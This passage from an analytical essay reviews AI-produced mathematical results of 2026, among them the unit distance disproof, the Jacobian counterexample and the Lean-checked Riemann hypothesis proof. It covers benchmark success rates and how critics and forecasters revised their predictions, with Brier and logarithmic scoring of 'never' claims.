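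Sawin explains why people hadn't found this counterexample. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one number field and let the region grow. Every field then gives exactly Erdős's old rate, so nothing suggests that changing the field could help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the mathematicians, had briefly looked for a counterexample with fields of limited size. He had thought of letting the size increase, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Most people were trying to prove the conjecture, while most of the model's written reasoning went into looking for a counterexample.

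### Who checked the unit distance proof

OpenAI was testing the model, a general-purpose one, on a collection of Erdős problems. Alon and colleagues report that it produced the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and Sellke and Sawhney of OpenAI verified the proof.

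Sellke and Sawhney then asked Litt to check the proof because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction, and he was soon convinced. The nine outside mathematicians approved the original and also published a complete proof of their own, so readers don't have to rely on the AI's version. Their proof is only a few pages long and needs one prime, where the model used many. They also identified earlier papers with closely related ideas, some of which the AI's paper did not cite properly.

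Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the argument in detail. He judged its importance instead, and said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". In May, confidence that the proof was correct therefore depended on the number theorists in the group, and no proof checker had been used.

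### Larger results from July to December

The first of the larger results is easy to check by hand, at least in part. A polynomial map moves each point of space to a new point by a formula that uses only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. If it is never zero, no two points that are very close together can land in the same place. According to the Jacobian conjecture, no two points at all can then do so. The counterexample sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

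- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). The last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other two take only slightly longer to work out.

Finding the formula was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao points out that as many as 1,299 unwanted coefficients in the determinant must vanish, while a polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a case. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the formula with Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They add that Alpöge's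 announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with the work that led to the map. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on September's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI formalized the whole result in Lean. It also describes parallel work by Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who built on a research programme started by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it.

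Scott Aaronson described the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) and the proofs of VP ≠ VNP in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). OpenAI described the local smoothing proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The details of the invariant subspace result come from the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026).

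| Date in 2026 | Result | What people contributed | Formal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions | Mathew prompted the question, and Claude Fable's work led to the formula | Yes, in Isabelle and Lean |
| 8 September | A fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in the Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents; Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about where the method came from | Yes, in Lean |
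| 6 October | The Unique Games Conjecture is true, so for many optimisation problems even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard | OpenAI released it as an AI proof | Yes, in Lean |
| 26 October | The local smoothing conjecture, on how sharply waves can focus, is true | OpenAI credits its models | Yes, in Lean |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Alpöge guided Claude's approach until near the end | Yes, in Lean and with several independent checkers |
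| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP: no short sequence of additions and multiplications computes a matrix quantity called the permanent | Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof | Yes, both in Lean |
| 2 December | The invariant subspace problem has a negative answer: some operators on infinite-dimensional Hilbert space preserve no closed subspace except the trivial ones | An internal Anthropic model found the argument and researchers confirmed it | Yes, a formal version passed proof checkers |

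The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed extensive checking because Alpöge's library has 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, bases its certification on four findings. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the library's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 modules passed Lean's kernel and that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. He used Anthropic's own Claude Code to run these checks, but the checking programs determined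 the results.

None of this shows who had the ideas. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that Alpöge was ahead of Claude for much of the work. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than the unit distance result, though the theorem is far more important.

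### What happens on a fixed list of problems

Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance proof, warned that the result doesn't show how many times an AI had claimed a proof and been wrong. FrontierMath Erdős, the test by Adamczewski and Bloom, counts failures too.

Each model had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had no human help or internet access, but could use a library of 476,000 mathematics papers and calculation software. Only a Lean proof counted. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%. The other four models resolved none: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All five are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, so these scores describe the models of about September 2026.

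Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Counting these, it resolved five of the 68.

| Problem | Subject | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
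| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks with many links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best earlier construction had reached about 0.22 × 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes. It first found a proof during the benchmark run, but at a cost of $405, so the result doesn't count towards the 3%.

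The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each conjecture resolved. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five successes. Both costs per success include failed attempts and are below the $100,000 per paper in Litt's bet with Besiroglu. However, Bloom's threshold of a high-level journal is lower than the *Annals*, and most of the five successes are outside number theory.

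### Has mathematics sped up?

A benchmark measures what a model can do under set conditions, but it doesn't show whether mathematicians as a whole are solving problems faster. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR tried to find out by collecting dated records of discoveries and looking for a change in pace around January 2026. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* concluded that discovery in mathematics had sped up somewhat, but that this was hard to measure. The discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply, while improvements to algorithms showed no clear change.

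New papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025, but the number of papers is a poor measure of how much people are discovering. METR also counted solutions to problems on five established lists of open problems. AI had helped to solve three items in 2026: the Jacobian conjecture and two from a list of 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green, one of them only in part. Mathematicians had solved just under two problems a year from Green's list between 2019 and 2025, so the numbers are too small to show much. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry had no AI solutions. Solutions to Erdős problems rose more clearly, but METR had to guess many of their dates.

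METR made this count before the autumn. At that time, six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, were still open. These included the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, so the same count in December would show a larger effect.

### How famous solutions and a low success rate fit together

A success rate of 3% can produce regular headlines if people try enough problems. If an AI has a 3% chance of solving each of 100 problems, the probability that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. Litt observed that the best autonomous results had come from AI working through entire lists of problems and solving some of them, as when OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem.

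But the chance varies widely between problems. GPT-6 Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, and solved none of 56 other conjectures in 172 attempts. If each of those 172 attempts had had a 3% chance, about five would have been expected to succeed, and the probability of no successes would have been about 0.5%. The 3% average therefore combines a few problems that the model can solve fairly reliably with many that it has little chance of solving.

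People can't easily tell which group a problem belongs to, because a famous problem may have a short solution. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one would be to try number fields of increasing size. He guesses that the whole series would be fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a closely related conjecture would need a longer series, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the question.

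The conditions of the test also lowered the score. A model may have found a correct argument but failed to put it into Lean. Bloom chose from the problems still open in August, after AI users had been working through the site for months, so the unit distance problem and other earlier successes were no longer available. The budgets were also far smaller than those of the largest efforts. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours, about 12,000 times the limit for one attempt in FrontierMath Erdős.

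The individual solutions are the right evidence for judging claims about what is possible at all. If a fundamental obstruction kept language models from going beyond their training data, none should have solved Problem 1196 or the unit distance problem without mathematical guidance. Neither solution refutes the narrower claim that AI can't invent new theories, since both relied heavily on known tools. The Unique Games proof may be better evidence against that claim, because the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that its construction is completely new.

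Success rates matter more for forecasts about reliability. Litt's bet depends mainly on whether AI will have a general ability to write outstanding papers by 2030, and a model that fails on 63 of 68 selected problems doesn't yet have that ability. The rates also count against a forecast at the other extreme. In August, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that "99% of the current questions" in mathematics would be completely solved by the end of 2026. For Bloom's list to fit that prediction, AI or people would have to settle nearly all of the remaining 63 conjectures within a few months.

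## How the forecasters responded

Litt conceded his bet with Besiroglu in early August 2026, less than 18 months after agreeing the terms, rather than waiting until 2030. No AI had yet written the kind of paper the bet required. Other doubters conceded less. Some replied that the solutions used only known methods or needed a great deal of human help, some that the systems were no longer really language models, and some that proving theorems had never been the point of mathematics. Any of these replies may be right, but people can find an objection to any result after they see it, so it matters whether they had stated the condition beforehand.

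### Litt and Wyeth concede

The bet grew out of a thread that Litt started on 9 March 2025 to mock exaggerated claims about AI. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt expected models to do high-quality research within a couple of decades, and Besiroglu expected it sooner. Litt wrote at the time that AI would quite likely be involved in an *Annals* paper by 2030, but was quite unlikely to produce one on its own.

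By February 2026 Litt expected to lose. In the essay that Marginal Revolution quotes, he wrote that he had misjudged the models that already existed, "let alone near-future models", and that the mistake showed more in the mood of his comments than in their content. Readers may well have remembered that mood even though the content was cautious.

Litt conceded in August partly because OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each. The problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. That number matters less for Litt's bet than it seems to, because the terms allow $100,000 of computing per paper. That would buy 50 attempts at $2,000 each, so a success rate of one in 50 might be enough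 even if failures count towards the cost.

Litt had no financial reason to concede early. Conceding guaranteed that he would lose $750, while waiting left him a chance to win $250 instead, unless AI was certain to succeed by 2030. If the probability of success was 95%, conceding lowered his expected payoff by about $50. His concession is good evidence of what he believed, but it doesn't show that AI can write such papers, and he told Be Giant that "it still has not happened".

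Litt explained that he had assumed a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now says is "definitely not true". The models do high-quality work in only a small part of mathematics. He had also noticed in 2025 that they knew more mathematics than any person but weren't doing the excellent research that a person with that knowledge would do. He concluded that they lacked some necessary abilities. Developers then supplied some of those abilities more easily than he expected, and the models' strengths made others unnecessary.

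That second surprise is a problem for many arguments about what machines can't do. People who make these arguments usually list the abilities that humans use for a task, find one that the machine lacks, and conclude that the machine will fail. Litt did this in his own list of obstacles from July 2025, which included long-term planning and consistency. Such a list can correctly describe how people do mathematics but still be a poor guide to whether a machine can do it.

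Wyeth's change of mind was about AI in general. In late 2025, Wyeth wrote that the account of language models behind the early-2025 predictions was already matching events poorly. Wyeth had underestimated how far reasoning models could improve, and had doubted that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, would work with the same kind of network. Wyeth also suspected that hope had distorted the earlier judgment by making it hard to see the AI companies as competent. But Wyeth still had not seen a very convincing original insight from a language model, and said the early-2025 view might yet prove closer to the truth.

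Wyeth later conceded a bet to another forecaster, addressed as Daniel, after seeing a score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The bet was apparently about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In 2025 Wyeth had suspected that much of the recent progress was an illusion, and had expected this to become clear in METR's measurements before the time horizon reached eight hours. Wyeth had made a checkable prediction and accepted the result, but the prediction was about software rather than chess or mathematics.

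In late 2025, Wyeth wrote that company publicity made it hard to judge the models' mathematics without using them, at least until they started solving seriously hard problems in a single attempt. This was close to a second condition, specific to mathematics. GPT-5.4 Pro met it in April 2026 by solving Problem 1196 from one prompt.

Some forecasters may have changed their minds too much after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecast date for a proof on the website Metaculus had moved from the 2040s in July to around 2035 shortly before the proof. Many people on the site don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. Within days of the proof, a real-money market on whether anyone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose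 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low and 50% was an overreaction.

### One mathematician's notes, a year apart

In August 2025 and again in August 2026, Aaron Pixton, who made no forecast, recorded how useful he found language models for his own research. Pixton (2025), in *Large Language Models in Math*, complained that they used only standard techniques and never seemed to find ideas tailored to a particular problem. He also found their proofs exhausting to check, because a mistake could be in any line. In one proof, the model treated odd and even n separately, but in the even case it assumed without comment that n/2 was odd, which is false when n is a multiple of 4.

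A year later, in *Large Language Models in Math* (2026), Pixton praised two results that models had produced with seemingly little human involvement: the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and the construction of a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. His own work had changed much less.

| Use | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to test examples | Helpful | Helpful, and much faster than doing it himself |
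| Finding relevant papers | Helpful | Helpful as a starting point |
| Explaining mathematics | Unhelpful | Poor, and summaries of papers can be dangerously wrong |
| Catching mistakes | Not useful for finding errors in papers | Good at checking whether he has missed something simple |
| Proving things | Not close to being useful | Not particularly useful, but a failed proof sometimes contains a new observation |

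Pixton estimates that models speed up his research by no more than about 15%, which means they save him at most about one hour in eight. They do best at coding and literature searches, which never took up much of his time. He spends most of it understanding the mathematics, by thinking alone or talking to colleagues.

In one recent case he asked a model to prove a statement by a method he suggested. The answer had four main steps. The first contained a small observation he hadn't made, and the other three relied on plausible claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair them before finding a better argument himself.

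His questions may also be poorly suited to the models. He often wants a good formula for something or a clear description of it, whereas most of the famous AI results settled whether a specific statement was true. Pixton says the base rate of success on problems known to be hard is quite low, which is consistent with the 3% in FrontierMath Erdős. He had never said what later models would be unable to do, so he had no prediction to retract or defend in either note.

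### Known methods, persistence and human help

Devlin called the disproof of the unit distance conjecture a real discovery that a leading journal would have published had a person made it. A graduate student who had done the same, he wrote, would now be a celebrity. But his explanation still fit the usual picture of language models. He wrote that the system was "of course" working with ideas and strategies that mathematicians had already explored. In his account, its contribution was to hypothesize that Erdős was wrong and to keep applying known approaches until one produced a counterexample.

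This is a fair description of the proof, since the number fields it used were well known. But "of course" implies that the conclusion follows from the kind of system that produced the proof, and by that reasoning no proof by a language model could ever contain a new idea. Testing the claim would require a standard for new ideas that also applies to human proofs. Tsimerman had thought of letting the size of the number fields increase but had been put off by it. The model went ahead with it, and whether that was a new idea or just persistence is partly a matter of taste.

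A narrower version existed before the result. In February 2026 Litt asked whether a model could invent a concept as important as a scheme, and the events of May did not settle that question. Anyone who says the disproof needed no new theory is applying a distinction Litt had already drawn. But someone who used to say that models could only reproduce their training data, and now says they can only apply known methods, has replaced a failed claim with one that is harder to test.

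Persistence is also an odd reason to discount a success. In 2025, Arora had cited AI's tirelessness as a reason to expect it to do well in mathematics. When a quality leads to success as one side predicted, the other side can't use that quality to dismiss the success.

In the outside mathematicians' paper on the disproof, Melanie Matchett Wood says she believes the experts who wrote it would have found a counterexample if they had met a month earlier to look for one and had spent as much time looking as they later spent studying the AI's solution. She may be right, but someone would first have had to ask for a counterexample, when most people were trying to prove the conjecture, and to invite specialists in the relevant number fields. Nobody knew to do either until the solution was available.

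The day after OpenAI's announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive" and advised people to read the fine print. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, later called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected to the widespread belief that AI had done it alone. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have found the proof without extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician.

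Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, largely supports him on the guidance. Alpöge says he was trying to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then began to leave him "in awe", and he gives one example. An older proof of a related theorem uses a device called multiplicity, which is hard to find among the whole numbers. The new proof replaces it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which would be 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected that line alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

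Other details in Marcus's post need correcting. He gave the proof's length as 250,000 pages, as Alpöge had. The next day Alpöge admitted that the number was a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the true length at 60,000 pages. Marcus also wrote, two days after the proof's release, that as far as he had heard it had introduced no new techniques or concepts, but Alpöge's announcement had already described some of the ideas as new.

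Marcus's main argument is that the proof depended on resources that other fields don't have, including Lean and its mathematical library, which contains more than two million lines of code that people wrote over many years. Medicine and business have nothing similar, so success in mathematics may not carry over to them. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and he deserves credit for stating that condition early. But because he expected AI to do well in mathematics, his prediction doesn't support people who expected it to fail there.

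The library also contained only a small part of what the proof required. Alpöge's code runs to 17 million lines. Williams thinks this is likely more than all the Lean code that people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

Marcus was mainly arguing with other people's conclusions, since his 2025 complaint about missing world models had included no forecast about theorems. For example, Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Alpöge's account fits Marcus's reading better, because the model needed a person to find the right setting and so had not overtaken that person in everything the proof required. But Marcus's point about guidance does not apply to the unit distance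 problem, where nobody gave the model mathematical help.

### Whether the systems are still language models

Another reply is that the original claim does not cover the new systems. Hay and LeCun made their claims about machines that predict text. Developers now also reward models for correct answers, so success at a task helps shape the final network, along with resemblance to human writing. The model may also run programs, read papers, send its work to a proof checker, and divide a problem among thousands of copies of itself. A network trained only to predict text, without these tools, might well have failed at every problem that AI has solved. LeCun used the phrase "in their purest form" in March 2025, so this distinction predates the results.

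However, the same people counted reasoning models as language models while those models still looked weak. LeCun dismissed written reasoning in the interview in which he used the phrase. In the same month, Ruthenis (2025) separately forecast in *A Bear Case* that reinforcement learning on language models would not usefully generalise beyond subjects in which answers are easy to verify. Wyeth listed the success of reasoning models and reinforcement learning among the things the early-2025 account had got wrong. If a system stops counting as a language model once it succeeds, the prediction that language models will fail cannot be disproved.

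This reply overstates the role of the tools. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in one attempt, and nobody used a proof checker. Price got the proof for Problem 1196 from a single prompt. Even where Lean was used, it could show that an argument was wrong but not which idea to try next. The reply is more convincing for the Navier–Stokes result, because 10,000 agents working together are hard to describe as one language model. Wyeth had made the same objection to FunSearch before any of these results.

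Someone can still claim that a network trained only to predict text, without rewards or tools, will never solve an open problem. That claim is clear and might be true, but it has little bearing on current AI because companies don't build their leading models that way.

### Theorems and understanding

Some mathematicians think the theorems matter less than the headlines suggest. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the "residue" of mathematics, and human understanding its product. In this account, people use their understanding to decide where to look, the search produces theorems, and people build new understanding by reading, explaining and teaching them. Machines have become good at producing theorems, but they do not yet decide which definitions are worth making, which Collas considers the other half of the work.

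Collas wrote most of the essay on 27 and 31 July 2026. OpenAI released its ten proofs on 1 August, as he was finishing, and he says they "fitted the argument without altering it". Those few days are weak evidence that he wasn't reacting to AI's success, especially since the unit distance result had come out two months earlier. But Collas also quotes a 1994 article by William Thurston, a Fields medallist, who rejected the idea that mathematicians measure their progress in theorems and wrote, "What we are producing is human understanding." Mathematicians therefore didn't start valuing understanding to console themselves about AI.

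The age of Thurston's argument doesn't help anyone who made a failed prediction. He was saying what mathematics is for, and a person can agree with him completely while expecting machines to prove all the theorems or none of them. Collas knows of nothing that would prevent a system from proposing its own definitions, and says he "would not bet against scale". He adds that this doesn't weaken his argument, since a person would still have to recognise which definitions were good. That may be so, but his argument is then compatible with any result, so it is no longer a forecast.

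The Riemann proof is his best example, although it appeared three months after the essay. Landymore reports that Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean without a paper explaining the argument, and said that most of it was probably unnecessary. Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they knew why. That gap began to narrow almost at once, when a version of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports computer checks that confirm the shorter version. It is still code, which people will have to turn into an explanation.

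Collas writes that a machine's proof adds nothing to the field's understanding until somebody has worked through it. Mathematicians quickly worked through the machine's proof for Problem 1196, but the idea they built on still came from the machine.

Collas has a more practical worry, that AI could prove results so quickly that mathematicians leave many fields at once. Thurston recalled that he proved so much about foliations, his first subject, that other mathematicians advised each other to stay away, and the field emptied within a couple of years even though plenty remained to discover. If AI had the same effect, fewer people would understand the growing number of theorems.

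### A qualification made in advance

Thane Ruthenis published *A Bear Case* on 5 March 2025, four days before Litt's thread. It predicted that no known method would lead to artificial general intelligence, a system that can do nearly any mental work a person can. Ruthenis was openly uncertain about mathematics, writing that letting models reason for millions of tokens "may or may not lead to math being solved. I expect it won't." Ruthenis added that solving mathematics "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". Ruthenis also thought models would probably beat FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2025, so success on that test would not count against the theory.

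A comment below the post, apparently also by Ruthenis, allows that models can go on solving harder puzzles without becoming generally intelligent. It describes all progress since GPT-3.5 as "window dressing", including the ability to solve "ever-more-complicated math/coding puzzles". According to the post, however, enough success in mathematics would put the whole theory in doubt. The two are compatible only if puzzles above some level of difficulty count against the theory, and Ruthenis didn't specify that level or what "solved" meant. The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof, but GPT-6 Astra had not solved 63 of Bloom's 68 selected conjectures. Ruthenis stated the condition in advance, but it was too vague for these results to settle the matter.

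Ruthenis also predicted in the post that there would be more reports of AI making innovations by itself, and that they would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. Ruthenis argued that in one earlier case, scientists had done "like 90% of the work" by choosing a problem they knew had an accessible answer, and had then picked the right hypothesis from the model's suggestions. The forecast was wrong for mathematics. That criticism doesn't apply to Problem 1196, which Price chose without knowing its history, or to the unit distance conjecture, which most specialists expected to be true.

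A qualification counts for more when a critic makes it in advance, because making it then requires giving something up. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two critics each give a 90% chance that AI is narrow, meaning skilled only at tasks with checkable answers, and a 10% chance that it is general. Both think a general AI would have a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem by a certain date, but they disagree about what a narrow AI could do.

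| | Critic who makes no allowance | Critic who makes the allowance in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a narrow AI solves the problem | 5% | 50% |
| Overall forecast that AI solves it | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5% | 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 50% = 50% |
| Belief that AI is narrow, after AI solves it | 4.5/9.5 ≈ 47% | 45/50 = 90% |

The first critic gave the result less than a one in ten chance and should now be much less sure that AI is narrow. The second critic can stay 90% confident that AI is narrow, but only by having given the result a 50% chance, which would have sounded very optimistic in early 2025. A critic who says afterwards that a narrow AI could always have done this wants to keep the second critic's confidence despite having made the first critic's forecast.

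Ruthenis falls between the two, having thought the results were possible but not expected them. The results should therefore weaken support for the theory somewhat, but less than if Ruthenis had ruled them out.

### Defending the chess claims

People who said that language models would stay weak at chess can still defend their predictions as stated. The best general model plays at an estimated FIDE rating of about 2130, about 370 points below a typical grandmaster. Massaro's prediction that language models will probably never win has not been disproved. Whether the models have remained "mediocre" depends on what Massaro meant by the word, since a player rated 2130 would beat most members of a chess club.

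The reasons given for the prediction have held up less well than the prediction itself. Critics in 2025 pointed to illegal moves and lost positions, but 99.5% of GPT-6 Astra's first attempts at a move are legal. The models now lose mostly because they choose worse moves than their opponents.

Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he describes as an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else. The comparison is unfair to Claude in one respect, since Claude is a general-purpose model and IBM built Deep Blue only to play chess. But the results in chess support his doubts about generalisation, because the companies whose models have proved famous theorems have not produced a general model that can reliably beat a chess master.

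Chess fits less well with the idea that AI succeeds wherever a machine can check the answers. A chess engine can grade every move within seconds, so chess is at least as easy to check as mathematics. Easy checking is therefore not enough for success if companies have little reason to train their models on the task.

People who still expect language models to fall short of grandmaster strength could avoid later arguments by settling a few terms now, most importantly whether extra chess training is allowed. The two Manifold markets treat this differently. Sceptics who exclude specially trained chatbots now are making a narrower prediction that is easier to defend, but if they wait until one has won to exclude them, their prediction has already failed.

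## How to score a claim of "never"

The mathematical results of 2026 surprised both people who had given them a 25% chance and people who had said they would never happen, but the second group was much further off. A scoring rule measures how much further by comparing each forecaster's probability with what happened.

### Two scoring rules

Let p be the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

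(p − o)²

so a forecast of 25% for an event that happens scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. The logarithmic score looks only at the probability given to the actual outcome. As a loss, it is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Lower numbers are better under both rules.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Logarithmic loss if it happens | Logarithmic loss if it doesn't |
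|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

Both rules reward honesty. Someone who believes that an event has probability q but announces p should expect a Brier score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. The logarithmic loss has the same property.

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most in how they score 1% and 0%. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% and another gives 0% to each of 100 unrelated events, and one of the events happens. Their average Brier scores are 0.0099 and 0.0100. Their average logarithmic losses are 0.056 and infinity, and no number of correct later forecasts can bring the second average down. The infinite penalty is harsh, but someone who gives an event no chance should be willing to bet any sum against it.

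Most people who say "never" probably don't mean exactly 0%, and the number a scorer picks for them greatly affects their score. If the event happens, the logarithmic loss is 3.00 for a forecast of 5% and 6.91 for one of 0.1%. Claude did give a number for the Riemann hypothesis. According to Mowshowitz, it put the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Given the proof, the loss for that forecast is 7.60, compared with 5.30 for 0.5%. Claude later said its biggest mistake was failing to treat the question itself as a hint that someone might already have a proof.

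### What waiting can show

Each year without the event is some evidence for a claim of "never", but no number of such years can confirm it. Suppose someone starts with even odds between "never" and a rival view that gives the event a 10% chance each year. After ten years without the event, the probability of "never" rises to 1/(1 + 0.9^10), or 74%, and after 20 years to 89%. If the rival view gives the event only a 1% chance each year, 20 years without it raise the probability of "never" to just 55%. Even a lifetime without the event therefore wouldn't rule out a rival view that gives it such a low yearly chance.

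A forecast of 1% by 2028 and 5% by 2035 is more informative than a claim of "never" because it commits the forecaster to a view of how the chance changes over time. Readers can also score each part on its date, whether or not the event has happened.

Even a numerical forecast can't be scored if nobody can tell whether the event has happened. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) asked people who believed in a fundamental limit to name in advance a specific capability that would prove them wrong if models achieved it. Around 2021, he had thought that next-token prediction could not produce more than a few coherent paragraphs, and he admitted that he had been wrong. He thought the last barrier might be generating new knowledge, but found that hard to define. Specifying a proof of a conjecture from a given list by a given date avoids this difficulty.

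### Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems

The best dated forecasts about open problems concern the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel for the probability that AI would solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The panel includes 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, who have very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and Karger (2025), who describe the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, set it up because public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts".

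The superforecaster Dan Mayland explained his forecasts of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. In July 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* gave 31%. The writer Benjamin Todd estimated 7% by December 2027, but calls that estimate "woefully off" in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

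| Forecast | Probability | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no | Logarithmic loss if yes | Logarithmic loss if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayland, by 2027 | 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| Todd, by December 2027 | 7% | 0.865 | 0.005 | 2.66 | 0.07 |
| Median expert, by 2030 | 20.4% | 0.634 | 0.042 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
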